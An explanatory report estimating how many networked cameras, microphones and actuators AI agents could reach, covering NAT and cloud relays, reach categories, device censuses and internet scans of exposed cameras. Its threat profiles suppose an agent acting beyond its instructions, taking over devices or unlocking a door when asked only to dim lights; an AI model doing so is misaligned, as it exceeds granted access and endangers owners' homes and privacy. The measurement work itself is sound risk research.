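# Measuring how many networked cameras, microphones and actuators AI agents can reach, and how fast the number grows

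## Sensors, actuators and the ways an agent can reach them

Many household and industrial objects now contain a small computer with a network connection. A video doorbell has a camera, a smart thermostat switches a boiler, and a smart lock has a motor that turns the bolt. Sensors are the parts that record their surroundings, and actuators are the parts that change something physical on command. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a network connection. It could use some of these sensors and actuators, either because an owner allows it or because security is weak. No published index gives the number of devices an agent could use or how fast that number grows. Anyone who wants an estimate has to assemble one from device censuses, internet-wide scans, smart-home security studies and tests of agents.

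In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), the security technologist Bruce Schneier described sensors as the eyes and ears of the internet, actuators as its hands and feet, and the software in between as its brain. He defined a robot as something that senses, thinks and acts, and said people were building one the size of the world without realising it. He later conceded in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* that the comparison is loose, because this robot has no single body, central brain or single goal, and different people control different parts of it. An agent with enough access could act as the brain for some of these sensors and actuators, and the aim here is to measure how many.

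Official definitions help to decide which devices to count. *IoT Definitions* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an "Internet of Things" (IoT) device as one with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. The idea is older than the term, and *Internet of Things (IoT) Component Capability Model for Research Testbed* (Simmon, 2020) gives the example of students at Carnegie Mellon University who put a vending machine on the network in the early 1980s so that they could check for cold drinks before walking over.

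### One camera, from lens to phone

Take an ordinary indoor camera on a home Wi-Fi network, whose owner is at work and wants to look at the living room.

Light passes through the camera's lens onto an image chip, and a processor turns the chip's readings into compressed video. To send the video over a network, the camera needs an IP address, a number that tells network equipment where to deliver each packet of data. The home's router, the box between the home network and the internet provider, assigns the camera a private address. *'Smart' security cameras*, advice for households from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives 192.168.0.127 as an example. Many homes have a device at that same address, but they don't conflict because a private address is used only within its own home network.

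An address gets a packet to the right machine, but one machine may run several programs that use the network. A port is a number that identifies one of them. A service is a program that waits at a port and replies to whoever makes contact. The camera might run a settings page at one port and a video stream at another. An official registry lists which service normally uses which port, under rules that Cotton, Eggert and colleagues set out in *Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Procedures* (2011), so a reply at a particular port is a fair clue to what kind of device sent it.

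A home usually has one public address, which the router shares among all the devices inside through network address translation (NAT). *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives an example in which a machine at the private address 10.0.0.10 sends a message from port 3017. The router replaces that address and port with its own public address, 138.76.28.4, and a free port, 1024. It records the pairing in a table, and when a reply arrives at port 1024, it reverses the swap and delivers the reply to the machine. If a packet arrives from outside without an earlier outgoing message, the table has no entry for it, so the router treats the packet as addressed to itself and does not forward it to a camera in the home.

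A firewall is software or equipment that passes or blocks traffic according to rules somebody chose. Engineers designed NAT, by contrast, to save addresses. It also blocks uninvited connections, which is a side effect but a large one. Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) argue in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* that this has held back the spread of botnets (networks of hijacked devices) through home equipment.

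So the owner's phone cannot simply open a connection to the camera. Most camera makers get around this by running a cloud relay. The camera opens an outgoing connection to this server, which NAT permits, and keeps it open. The phone also connects to the server, which passes messages between the two. According to *Peer-to-Peer Communication Across Network Address Translators*, this works whenever both ends can reach the server, but it adds delay and uses the server's processing power and bandwidth. Makers therefore often try a direct link first. Reolink, a camera maker, says in *Introduction to P2P or UID* that its main server keeps the register of camera identifiers and a relay server carries the data only if the direct link fails. Some routers filter so strictly that a relay is often the only practical option, according to *Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web*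 (2026).

Outside traffic has now reached a camera that has no public address and sits behind a router that refuses incoming connections, and the owner can see the living room. The owner probably did nothing special to set this up. Reolink turns remote access on by default on every product that supports it except recorders, and its battery-powered cameras have no setting to turn it off. The viewer still needs the right login.

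An agent can also reach the same camera by other routes. The owner can set up port forwarding, a permanent entry in the router's table that sends anything arriving at a certain public port to the camera. Rye and colleagues note that webcams commonly have such a rule. On many routers, a feature called UPnP lets a device request the rule by itself. The NCSC advises households to consider disabling both UPnP and port forwarding. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has so many addresses that a provider can give each home a whole block of them, and the camera may then have its own public address. Its protection then depends on whether the router has a working firewall and on how hard the address is to guess. An agent running on a laptop inside the home needs no route through the router.

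### Levels of reach

The same camera can thus be in quite different positions with respect to an outsider. Six terms cover them.

| Term | Meaning | How the camera gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | In use and connected to some network, whether or not an outsider can contact it | The owner joins it to the home Wi-Fi |
| Reachable | An agent's traffic can get to it by some route | The maker's remote access is on |
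| Exposed | Reachable, and answers directly on the public internet | The owner adds a port-forwarding rule |
| Open | Reachable, and gives data or takes commands without any login | The video stream has no password |
| Granted | The owner has given an agent permission to use it | The owner connects an AI assistant to the camera |
| Usable | A given agent could read or command it | The camera is open or granted, or the agent can take it over |

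A device can fit one category in the table without fitting those before it. An exposed camera with a strong password and current software may be usable only by its owner. If a camera's video stream has no password but its router blocks all connections from outside, an agent on the family laptop can open the stream, but nobody outside the home network can.

Attackers can also reach cameras that are not exposed to the public internet. In October 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned of break-ins to cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua. The attackers appear to have gone through the maker's cloud service, which connects to devices even behind firewalls, as Antoniuk reported in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (2026). A scan of public addresses would not have found those cameras. The team did not say how many devices the attackers had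 compromised, so the case is little help in estimating how many cameras can be reached this way.

Whether a device is reachable always depends on who is trying to reach it, which complicates the definition for cameras behind cloud relays. If the relay passes a stranger's login attempt on to the camera, strangers can reach the camera. If the maker's server checks the password itself and rejects the stranger, none of the stranger's traffic gets to the camera, and only an agent that has a valid login or can get past the server can reach it.

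Cameras also move between levels without anyone touching them. A newly discovered flaw can make a locked camera usable overnight, and a software update can reverse that, so any count needs a date.

### Whose agent, and on whose behalf

Reach depends on the agent, so every count needs an agent profile that specifies the agent's skill, tools (including where on the network it starts), credentials, time and budget. Without a profile, "An AI agent could use ten million cameras" has no definite meaning. Three situations call for different profiles.

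In one case, a person uses an agent to attack other people's devices. The person supplies the goal, and perhaps money and a list of leaked passwords. The devices' owners haven't given the agent access, so the count includes only open devices and those the agent can take over.

Another case is an agent that acts beyond its instructions. Nobody asked it to break into anything, and it starts with whatever its task provided, such as a rented server, an office network or somebody's saved logins. A count for this case covers the devices the agent could use if it tried. How often agents try has to be measured separately, and attempts could be very rare even if the count is large.

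An agent can also use devices without breaking into them, when their owner gives it access. In September 2026 Google announced a way for people's own AI agents to operate their smart-home devices through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside tools (Li, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*, 2026). An agent with permission can still do the wrong thing, for instance if it misunderstands a request.

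The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an owner connects both the lights and the front-door lock to an agent and asks it to dim the lights, but the agent also unlocks the door. The agent went beyond its instructions but overcame no security, so the lock counts as a granted device. The count leaves out how agents use their permissions, because including that behaviour would make the number impossible to check.

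The number of devices granted to an agent depends on whether one counts a single assistant or all copies of the same model. One assistant in one home may control a dozen devices, while all the copies, across all customers, may control millions. Both counts are legitimate, and a profile should make clear which it uses. The larger count matters if the copies share a fault or if someone compromises them all at once.

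### The quantity to be measured

For one class of device, say indoor cameras, the quantity is:

usable devices = installed devices × share reachable × share of those usable by the stated agent profile

or, in symbols, U = N × r × u. The last factor splits further. Let s be the share of reachable devices that are open or granted, which the agent can use without any attack. Let t be the takeover rate, the share of the remaining reachable devices that the agent could gain use of. Then

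u = s + (1 − s) × t

The total over all devices is the sum of U over the classes. Calculating U class by class helps because owners connect and protect doorbells very differently from industrial valves.

The second share, the takeover rate, has to be measured on reachable devices. If a laboratory buys twenty camera models and an agent takes over four of them, the takeover rate is 20% of the models tested. The rate among cameras that strangers can reach could be much higher, because those cameras may be older or their owners may never have changed a password. It could also be lower, if the four weak models sell badly. Multiplying the reachable share of one population by the takeover rate of another doesn't give a valid estimate for either.

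Estimates of the reachable share can count devices twice, because routes overlap. Reolink lists three methods of remote viewing for security cameras: its identifier system, port forwarding, and a cloud-based camera service. One camera can have two of these at once. An owner who sets up port forwarding may well leave the maker's remote access on, since it is on by default. Adding up the cameras found by each route then counts some of them twice. If A devices are reachable by one route, B by another and C by both, the number reachable by at least one route is A + B − C.

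Often nobody knows C, but the total must be at least the larger of A and B, and it cannot exceed A + B or the number installed. Reporting that range is better than assuming the routes are independent, because default settings and owners' habits affect both. A camera may require a login by one route but not by the other, and it counts once as usable if any route works.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. A country has 1,000,000 indoor cameras of a certain kind. Strangers' traffic can reach 700,000 of them through the makers' clouds, and 80,000 answer directly on the public internet. Both counts include the same 60,000 cameras, so the number reachable is 700,000 + 80,000 − 60,000 = 720,000, and r is 0.72. If the overlap were unknown, the number reachable could be anywhere from 700,000 to 780,000.

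Of the 720,000 reachable cameras, 7,200 are open. Owners have given copies of a popular AI assistant access to another 36,000. The takeover rate for the stated profile is 2%.

| Situation | Open | Granted | Taken over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses an agent to attack | 7,200 | 0 | 14,256 | 21,456 |
| All copies of the assistant, keeping to devices their owners gave them | 0 | 36,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
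| The same copies, acting beyond their instructions | 7,200 | 36,000 | 13,536 | 56,736 |

In the last row, the share open or granted is 0.06, so the formula gives u = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 0.0788, and 1,000,000 × 0.72 × 0.0788 = 56,736. In the first row, nobody has granted the stranger anything, so slightly more devices remain that could be taken over.

The three counts of the same cameras differ widely and change for different reasons. If a more skilled agent doubles the takeover rate to 4%, the stranger's total rises by about two thirds, to 35,712, but the middle row does not change. If twice as many owners connect their cameras to the assistant, the middle row doubles. A rising total could reflect more devices, more connections or better agents, and telling these apart requires growth arithmetic.

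The totals also count every camera the agent could use, even if it couldn't use them all at once. Suppose the 2% rate assumes one hour of effort per camera. A single agent would then need about 81 years to try all 712,800 cameras that are neither open nor granted to the stranger, and a thousand copies would need about a month. A profile that sets time and budget per device measures how vulnerable the population is, while one that sets them in total measures how much a particular attacker could collect. Published figures often don't make clear which was used.

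### What counts as one device

The example took it for granted that a camera is a camera. Real equipment is messier.

In Reolink's recorder kits, only the recorder has a remote identifier, not the cameras added to it. A shop with one recorder and 16 cameras therefore looks like a single device from outside, but anyone who logs in to the recorder may see all 16 views. The recorder hardly qualifies as an IoT device under NIST's definition, since it may have no sensor. It makes sense to count the 16 cameras and treat the recorder as the route to them. The same applies to older cameras connected to the recorder by video cable, because their pictures reach the network even though the cameras have no network interface.

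A reasonable unit to count is the physical object that holds a sensor or an actuator, with a note of whether it has a camera, a microphone or an actuator. A phone with several microphones is one device with a microphone, because they all pick up sound from the same place. A robot vacuum with a camera is one device that appears under both sensors and actuators, so the two columns will add up to more than the number of devices. The Roborock Saros Z70, which Huq and Reyes describe in *Agentic Edge AI*, has two cameras and a folding arm that moves obstacles out of its way, but it still counts once. A plain count doesn't weight devices by what they can do, so the Z70 counts the same as a light bulb even though it can do more.

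A count of what agents could reach should include phones and laptops, but on a separate line, because there are so many of them that they would otherwise dominate the total. The US *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act* of 2020 excludes smartphones and laptops from its definition of IoT devices, on the ground that people already understand how to secure them. Simmon likewise does not class a microphone or camera as a sensor when it serves as an interface for a human user. Both definitions suit their purposes, but a laptop's microphone picks up sound in the room whatever its maker meant it for.

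Some parts are present but switched off, such as a microphone that the owner has disabled in the camera's app. Simmon calls these latent capabilities and notes that either a trusted person or a malicious one might enable them. A count should exclude the microphone if the agent can only view the video, but should probably include it if the agent controls the settings. Simmon's model treats a thermostat purely as an actuator if it accepts a target temperature but doesn't share its readings, because nobody outside the device can use its sensor.

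Most of the available evidence does not count physical objects. Internet-wide scans count addresses that reply, which can understate or overstate the number of devices. One address may stand for a recorder with 16 cameras, or for a home with several forwarded devices. Rye and colleagues observed that under IPv6 a single device may hold two addresses, one assigned by the router and one it generated for itself. Scans also miss a lock that speaks only a short-range radio protocol such as Zigbee, because it has no internet address, although an agent with access to the lock's hub could still operate it.

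## Counting the devices that exist

The first factor in the formula is N, the number of installed devices. Figures for it usually come from market research firms. One of them, IoT Analytics (2026), estimates that 21.1 billion devices were connected worldwide at the end of 2025, not including phones and computers. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports the firm's estimate of 18.5 billion for a year earlier and its forecast of 39 billion for 2030. In late November 2026, the recent articles on the firm's site, including *IoT gateways market*, announced no newer total, but one reported that shipments of cellular modules, the parts that connect a device to a mobile network, rose 15% in the first half of 2026.

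### From sales to a stock

Devices with a SIM card are the easiest to count, because each has a subscription and operators know how many subscriptions they serve. China Mobile reported 1.48 billion IoT connections at the end of 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026), which summarises work by the research firm Berg Insight. Operators count connections, so a lorry with a factory-fitted modem and a separate fleet tracker counts twice.

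A camera on home Wi-Fi has no subscription to count, so analysts have to infer the number of such cameras from sales or surveys. If makers shipped the same number of devices every year, the stock in use would equal annual shipments multiplied by the average life in years. When sales are growing, the older batches are smaller, so the stock is somewhat lower. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 5 billion shipments in 2025 and 21 billion active devices at the end of that year. If shipments had been growing by 8% a year, the rate Transforma forecasts for the next decade, those figures would imply that a device lasts about five years.

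With the same sales and a life of six years, the stock would be 25 billion. One extra year of assumed life adds over 3 billion devices, which is more than the total growth in 2025 according to IoT Analytics' figures. Transforma's actual method is much more detailed, covering more than 250 applications country by country. But lifetimes are hard to observe at any level of detail, because people don't report when they throw a device away. Some buyers also never connect the device.

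*IoT forecast* (Mackenzie, 2020) describes how the consultancy Analysys Mason estimates the number of connected devices in 84 countries. For modems built into cars, its analysts start from car sales, then apply the share of new cars with a built-in SIM and the rate at which owners replace cars. For private security cameras, they start from the number of households and businesses, then apply industry and public estimates of how many have cameras. For cameras in public places, even the starting number is the firm's own estimate, based on whatever figures individual countries have published. The vehicle estimate therefore rests on much firmer data than either camera estimate.

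### Why one firm counts 21 billion and another 4 billion

Analysys Mason's total for 2025 is just over 4 billion (Saunders, 2026, *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*). That is about a fifth of the totals from IoT Analytics and Transforma.

| Firm | Total at end of 2025 | Types of connection included | Of which on mobile networks |
|---|---|---|---|
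| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | Short-range and long-range | About 4.6 billion |
| Transforma | 21 billion | Short-range and long-range | 2.4 billion |
| Analysys Mason | Just over 4 billion | Mainly mobile and low-power wide-area networks | Not given separately |
| Berg Insight | 4.2 billion | Mobile networks only | 4.2 billion |

Most of the gap comes from short-range radio. About 80% of Transforma's devices use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, Zigbee or similar. Analysys Mason counts devices on mobile networks and on low-power wide-area networks, which carry small messages over long distances for equipment such as water meters. Mackenzie's definitions also allow for a few applications with a dedicated fixed line. Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT reached new heights in 2025* (2026) gives about 4.8 billion for mobile and low-power networks together, so 4 to 5 billion is a reasonable total for that narrower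 group. That total leaves out most indoor cameras, because they use Wi-Fi.

The two larger totals, from IoT Analytics and Transforma, are both about 21 billion, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because the firms count different mixes of devices. IoT Business News reports that mobile networks carry 22% of IoT Analytics' connections, or about 4.6 billion, which is nearly twice Transforma's figure for mobile connections. Transforma must therefore count about 2 billion more devices of other kinds than IoT Analytics does.

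Much of the disagreement over mobile connections seems to be about China. Transforma counts 2.4 billion connections worldwide and places 54% of them, about 1.3 billion, in China. China Mobile alone reports more than that. Berg Insight attributes 2.95 billion connections to the three big Chinese operators and 1.25 billion to all others. Transforma's figure for the rest of the world is 1.1 billion, so the two firms nearly agree outside China. The Chinese operators may count SIM cards that no working device uses, or Transforma may define a device more narrowly.

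None of these totals includes phones or computers, except possibly Transforma's, which has no stated rule on them. IoT Analytics' *Our areas of coverage* excludes computers, tablets and smartphones, along with items that have only a radio tag or a QR code. Mackenzie's definition covers SIM cards that typically work unattended and excludes mobile broadband. These exclusions leave out most of the world's networked microphones and many of its cameras.

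Two figures indicate roughly how many devices IoT counts leave out. *IoT-Connected Devices Now Outnumber Non-Connected* (McKendrick, 2020) gives IoT Analytics' total of 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020, of which 11.7 billion were IoT devices. The other 10 billion were phones, laptops and other computers. Berg Insight's 4.2 billion IoT connections made up about 32% of all mobile subscriptions at the end of 2025, so there were roughly 9 billion other subscriptions, mostly for phones. The number of phones in use is lower, since some people have two SIM cards in one handset.

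The 21 billion also includes many devices that matter little to this measurement. Transforma expects inventory devices, particularly electronic price labels on shop shelves, to be one of the two largest groups by 2035. About 24% of IoT Analytics' connections, or 5 billion, use Bluetooth, and an agent could reach most of those devices only through a nearby phone, computer or hub.

### Cameras, microphones and actuators

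Separate counts of cameras, microphones and actuators would be more useful for this measurement than a total for all devices, but the public figures are patchy.

| Class | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-connected cameras | 1.2 billion (2026) | One consultancy's estimate, with no range |
| Phones (microphones and cameras) | Up to about 9 billion (2025) | Counts subscriptions, including some without a phone |
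| Smart speakers, televisions, earbuds | No separate worldwide total | Analysts combine them with other products |
| Vehicles | 400 million outside China (2025) | Counts connections, including trackers |
| Utility meters and similar | 240 million outside China (2025) | Mostly sensors |
| Locks, thermostats, robots, solar inverters, chargers, industrial controllers | No good worldwide count | Sales data rarely show how many are online |

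The estimate of 1.2 billion cameras comes from the security consultancy S-RM, as cited in *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War* (Michaels, Peled and Czerny, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article from October. The article describes these cameras as security systems, doorbells, traffic cameras and baby monitors. The estimate presumably excludes phones, since including them would make it many times higher. It equals about 6% of IoT Analytics' total, and one camera for every seven people alive. Both ratios seem believable, but given how analysts estimate camera numbers, an error of several hundred million in either direction would not be surprising, so the estimate is best read as "around a billion".

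Microphones are harder to count, and phones far outnumber all other devices that have them. Transforma groups televisions and smart speakers together as audiovisual equipment. Even an exact total for that group would not show how many devices have microphones, because some televisions have none and others have one only in the remote control. Earbuds have microphones too, but they normally connect through a phone. Counting them separately makes sense for an agent that controls the phone and can choose which microphone to use, although both usually pick up the same conversation.

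Vehicles are the best-counted actuators. Saunders gives 400 million automotive connections outside China. Analysys Mason's automotive category has included built-in modems, devices that owners add later and fleet-management units, so the number of vehicles is smaller. According to IoT Analytics, General Motors alone passed 16 million connected vehicles in 2021, and Toyota passed 10 million. Not every connection lets someone operate the vehicle. A tracker that reports a van's position is a sensor, but a built-in modem may let the owner unlock the doors from a phone.

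Another 240 million connections outside China are for utilities, mainly meters that send periodic readings. Some electricity meters can also cut off the supply remotely, but the total isn't broken down to show how many.

There are no good worldwide counts of most of the other actuators people worry about. The list of applications in Mackenzie's 2020 methodology has entries for vending machines, streetlights, rubbish skips and pets, but none for door locks, thermostats, solar inverters or car chargers. Transforma has broad groups for building automation and building lighting, and expects more than 3 billion devices in each by 2035, but it doesn't publish how many of them operate a lock or valve. Energy statistics usually give solar power in gigawatts rather than by number of inverters. Industrial controllers are often on a factory's own wired network, where no telecom operator bills for them,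 and internet-wide scans can find only those exposed to the internet.

For these classes, N may have to come from manufacturers. A company whose locks check in with its servers knows how many are online. Few manufacturers publish the number, and those that do tend to announce round milestones, such as when the construction equipment maker Caterpillar passed 1.5 million connected machines in 2024.

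### Looking inside homes

Scanning a home network from a computer already on it is a more direct way to count devices. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Considered*, did this with the antivirus company Avast, whose Windows software lets customers check their own network for insecure devices. They used scans that customers started in December 2018, in homes that had agreed to share data (Avast asked during installation, and people could opt out). The scans found 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes. That count includes computers, phones and routers, and every home in the sample has at least one computer and one router.

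The software contacts each device on the network and records its replies. It also reads the hardware address, whose first part usually identifies the manufacturer. It then applies about 1,000 handwritten rules that match identifying text, such as a product's name in the title of a settings page. These rules identified 60% of a random test sample, and the software used machine-learning classifiers for the rest. Of 1,000 devices labelled by hand, the whole system assigned a type to 92%, with 96% accuracy.

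Those figures slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy, because common devices dominate the sample. The macro F1 score, which counts both missed and wrong identifications and weights every device type equally, was 0.80 out of a possible 1. This suggests that the classifier made more mistakes on rare types, and household actuators were rare at the time. It also mistook Nest products, which include thermostats, for mobile phones, and the researchers had to correct this by hand.

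About 71% of North American homes had at least one IoT device, compared with under 9% in South Asia. Kumar and colleagues counted printers, game consoles and televisions as IoT, and these made up most of the devices in many regions. Cameras were 3.7% of IoT devices in North America and 54.5% in South Asia. That sounds like an enormous difference in surveillance, but 4.1% of South Asian homes had a camera and 3.9% of North American ones did. The South Asian homes just had very little else. (North America was also the only region where voice assistants were common, at nearly 10% of homes.)

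Cameras were also concentrated in homes with many IoT devices. In Eastern Europe, they made up 5.3% of IoT devices in homes with one such device and 42.7% in homes with ten. A survey that missed a few heavily equipped homes could therefore miss a large share of the cameras.

The sample is huge but not representative. Eastern Europe supplied 27% of the homes and North America 8%, because that is where Avast had its customers, so the researchers avoided worldwide comparisons. The sample also leaves out homes without a Windows computer, devices that were switched off during the scan, and lights or locks behind a hub.

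The closest recent successor is a report by Bitdefender (2025), which sells security for home networks, and the router maker Netgear. It covers 6 million homes and 58 million devices, and gives an average of 22 connected devices per home. But 58 million devices across 6 million homes is fewer than ten per home. The average may come from a different group of homes, or the two figures may count different things. The previous year's edition, described in HiddenWires' *Report suggests TVs are more vulnerable to cyber-attack than other smart devices*, reported 21 devices per home across 3.8 million homes, with 31% of the devices in a category called "other".

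Kumar and colleagues found an average of 5.4 devices per home and Bitdefender found 22, but the homes are too different for these figures to show that the number has quadrupled. Bitdefender's households have security technology on their home network, and they may well own more gadgets than an average Avast customer did in 2018.

Nothing comparable exists for workplaces in general. Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks* (2025) covers over 27 million devices, including ordinary managed equipment, at 1,803 customers of the company's security products. These customers average about 15,000 devices each, so the sample leans heavily towards large organisations and is a poor guide to small businesses, such as a corner shop with two cameras.

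### Recognising devices from their traffic

An internet provider can see which servers a household contacts, although NAT hides the individual devices in the home from it. A doorbell, for example, regularly contacts its maker's servers even when nobody is at the door.

*A Haystack Full of Needles* (Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2020) counted devices across a European provider with 15 million subscriber lines. The researchers first ran 96 devices from 40 manufacturers in two laboratories and routed the traffic through one of the provider's lines to learn which servers each device used. They then discarded servers that also hosted unrelated services, since a connection to one of those could come from an ordinary web browser. The remaining servers let them recognise devices from 31 of the 40 manufacturers. In November 2019 they looked for traffic to those servers across all subscribers, using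 only the headers of a small sample of packets.

They found IoT activity on about 20% of lines. Around 14% had a device that used Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. This is close to the market penetration of about 12% that national surveys reported for Alexa that June, although market penetration is slightly different from activity on a particular day.

The method mostly undercounts devices. It counts a line with five cameras once, and it misses Google Home speakers and Apple TV because they relied on shared servers. It also misses many idle devices. In an hour under the researchers' preferred settings, it found 72% of the devices it could in principle recognise if they were in use, but only 40% if they were idle. After three days, the figures were 96% and 76%. Watching for longer, however, counts some households twice because they change address.

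False alarms are harder to rule out. When the researchers switched on only some of their devices, the method reported no others. But they could not test products they didn't own, and a fridge with Alexa built in may look much like a speaker.

The two censuses' estimates of the share of homes with a smart device differ almost threefold. Kumar and colleagues found an IoT device in 57% of Western European homes in 2018, while Saidi and colleagues found IoT activity on 20% of lines a year later. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues counted any home with a printer or a game console, and Saidi and colleagues looked for devices resembling the 56 products in their laboratories.

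Neither study can confirm a worldwide total, but the in-home scans give some reason to doubt Transforma's figure of 21 billion devices. Transforma attributes almost 60% of these, or over 12 billion, to consumers. The world has a little over two billion households, so that is an average of five or six devices per household. In the 2018 scans, only about a quarter of Eastern European homes and a fifth of those in sub-Saharan Africa had any IoT device, even though all the scanned homes had a computer and antivirus software. Transforma's total could still be right, but only if seven years of later sales and the Bluetooth gadgets that the scans miss make a very large difference.

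### How old forecasts turned out

*Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (Kelly, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2020) quoted a projection from the data company Statista of 75.44 billion IoT devices by 2025, about 3.6 times the number IoT Analytics later counted. All but one of IoT Analytics' own forecasts for 2025 were closer to that count.

| Forecast for 2025 | Date | Number | Compared with 21.1 billion |
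|---|---|---|---|
| Statista | Quoted in 2020 | 75.4 billion | 258% too high |
| IoT Analytics | 2018 | About 21.5 billion | 2% too high |
| IoT Analytics | Early 2020 | 20 billion | 5% too low |
| IoT Analytics | Late 2020 | 30 billion | 42% too high |
| IoT Analytics | September 2024 | About 21.4 billion | 1% too high |

Most of Statista's error seems to come from its starting point. Its figure for 2018 was 23.14 billion, already more than IoT Analytics counted seven years later, so Statista must have used a broader definition or counted badly. Its growth rate was about 18% a year. IoT Analytics had 9.5 billion devices for the end of 2019, a figure that Saidi and colleagues cite. Growth at the same rate from there gives about 26 billion for 2025, which is still too high, but only by a quarter.

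IoT Analytics' near-perfect forecast from 2018 is partly luck. Two years later, with more data and a shorter period to predict, the same firm was wrong by 9 billion devices. This table also judges the firm's forecasts against its own later count, so if the firm changed its definitions in between, some of these errors would shrink or grow. Earlier forecasts had also missed badly. According to IoT Business News, early expectations for cellular IoT were 50 billion devices by 2020. That year ended with 11.7 billion IoT devices of every kind.

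This record is a reason to leave the forecast of 39 billion devices in 2030 out of any estimate of present reach. That forecast requires growth of about 13% a year. Transforma starts from almost the same number but expects about 9% a year to 2035, which would give roughly 32 billion in 2030 if growth were steady. The difference of 7 billion is several times the estimated total number of cameras.

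## Scanning the public internet for exposed devices

Sales figures and scans of home networks show roughly how many devices exist. Researchers measure how many of them answer directly on the public internet by contacting every public address and recording what replies. This exposure is the easiest kind of reach to measure, because an internet scan needs no help from owners or manufacturers. The scan gives only a minimum for the reachable share r, because it misses devices that can be reached only through a manufacturer's cloud.

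### One scan, step by step

Suppose the owner of the indoor camera described earlier has added a port-forwarding rule. A scanner, a computer running survey software, sends a packet to the forwarded port at the home's public address to request a connection. The router forwards the packet to the camera, which accepts the connection.

So far the scanner has found something that accepts connections, but it could be almost anything. Some network equipment accepts connections on every port without running a service behind any of them. The scanner therefore sends a few standard opening messages, such as a request for a web page or the greeting used by RTSP, a common protocol for streaming video. A camera might reply with a login page that has the camera's model name in the title.

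The software stores the reply and compares it with fingerprints, which are rules that link particular replies to particular products. For a 2025 camera survey, the security-ratings company Bitsight built its fingerprints from the icons, titles and technical headers of popular brands' web pages (Paganini, 2025, *Exposed eyes*). If a fingerprint matches, the scanner's record might read "indoor camera, this model, asks for a login", with the address, port and date. The date is needed because a week later the camera may have a different address, or its owner may have removed the rule that made it reachable.

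Responsible researchers stop there and do not try any passwords, so a scan can count exposed devices and open ones but cannot measure the takeover rate.

### How Shodan and Censys work

A single scan covers a few ports from one place at one time. The search engines Shodan (launched in 2009) and Censys (2015) scan continuously and keep the results, so a user can look up a type of device without contacting any devices. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe how the search engine does this and compare it with its competitors. They all work for Censys, which comes out best in nearly every comparison, but they explain their tests in enough detail for a competitor to repeat them.

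Censys sends about 26.5 million probes per second. IPv4, the older addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so at that rate it takes under three minutes to try one port at every address. Each address has over 65,000 ports, however, and trying them all would take about four months even if Censys did nothing else. It therefore tries roughly 200 important ports every day and works through the rest over nine months. Statistical models also guess where services are likely to be, based on where earlier scans found them. (The newer IPv6 has far too many addresses to try one by one.)

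Censys scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, and contacts every service it knows about at least once a day. If a camera doesn't reply, scanners in the other two locations try it over the next 24 hours. Censys removes the camera from its records if it hasn't replied for 72 hours. A shorter limit would drop devices that had only lost their connection briefly, and a longer one would keep devices that are no longer there.

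The limit greatly affects the totals. In 2024, Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and then checked which of the listed services were still there.

| Search engine | Services listed | Estimated to be live, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 403 million |
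| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 270 million |

ZoomEye listed the most services but had fewer than half as many live ones as Censys. Some of its entries were over three years old, and about a third of Fofa's were duplicates. An article that takes its total from a search engine's results page can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, even if it identifies the devices correctly. The totals also count services rather than devices, so a camera with both a settings page and a video stream counts as two.

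Even Censys misses many services. Durumeric and colleagues compared its records with a separate random scan and estimated that it covers 98% of services on the ten busiest ports but only 62% across all ports. Cameras are often on unusual ports. In *Internet-Exposed RTSP* (2026), a survey by the Dutch scanning company Modat, 44% of video services were not on the standard RTSP port.

### Three counts of exposed cameras

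Three recent surveys tried to count cameras whose feeds anyone can watch. *Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet* (Cruz, 2025) reports over 40,000. *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required* (Zukas, 2026), a study for Mysterium VPN, reports 21,786. Modat reports 8,074.

| Survey | Where the data came from | Exposed | Open | Test for "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
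| Bitsight, 2025 | Its own scan for cameras with a web page or an RTSP stream | Not part of the headline count | Over 40,000 | Video or screenshots available without a login |
| Mysterium VPN, May 2026 | Totals from a public index of devices | Over 3 million cameras and recorders | 21,786 | The index holds a still image taken without a login |
| Modat, March 2026 | Its own scanning platform, RTSP only | 973,819 video services | 8,074 | Modat captured a frame without a login |

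Modat's number is lower than Mysterium's mainly because it covers only one protocol, RTSP. Of the 21,786 open feeds in Mysterium's count, 9,746 used RTSP, and the rest used methods that Modat didn't look for. The RTSP count is within about 20% of Modat's total from two months earlier, which is quite good agreement for two surveys with different data and tests.

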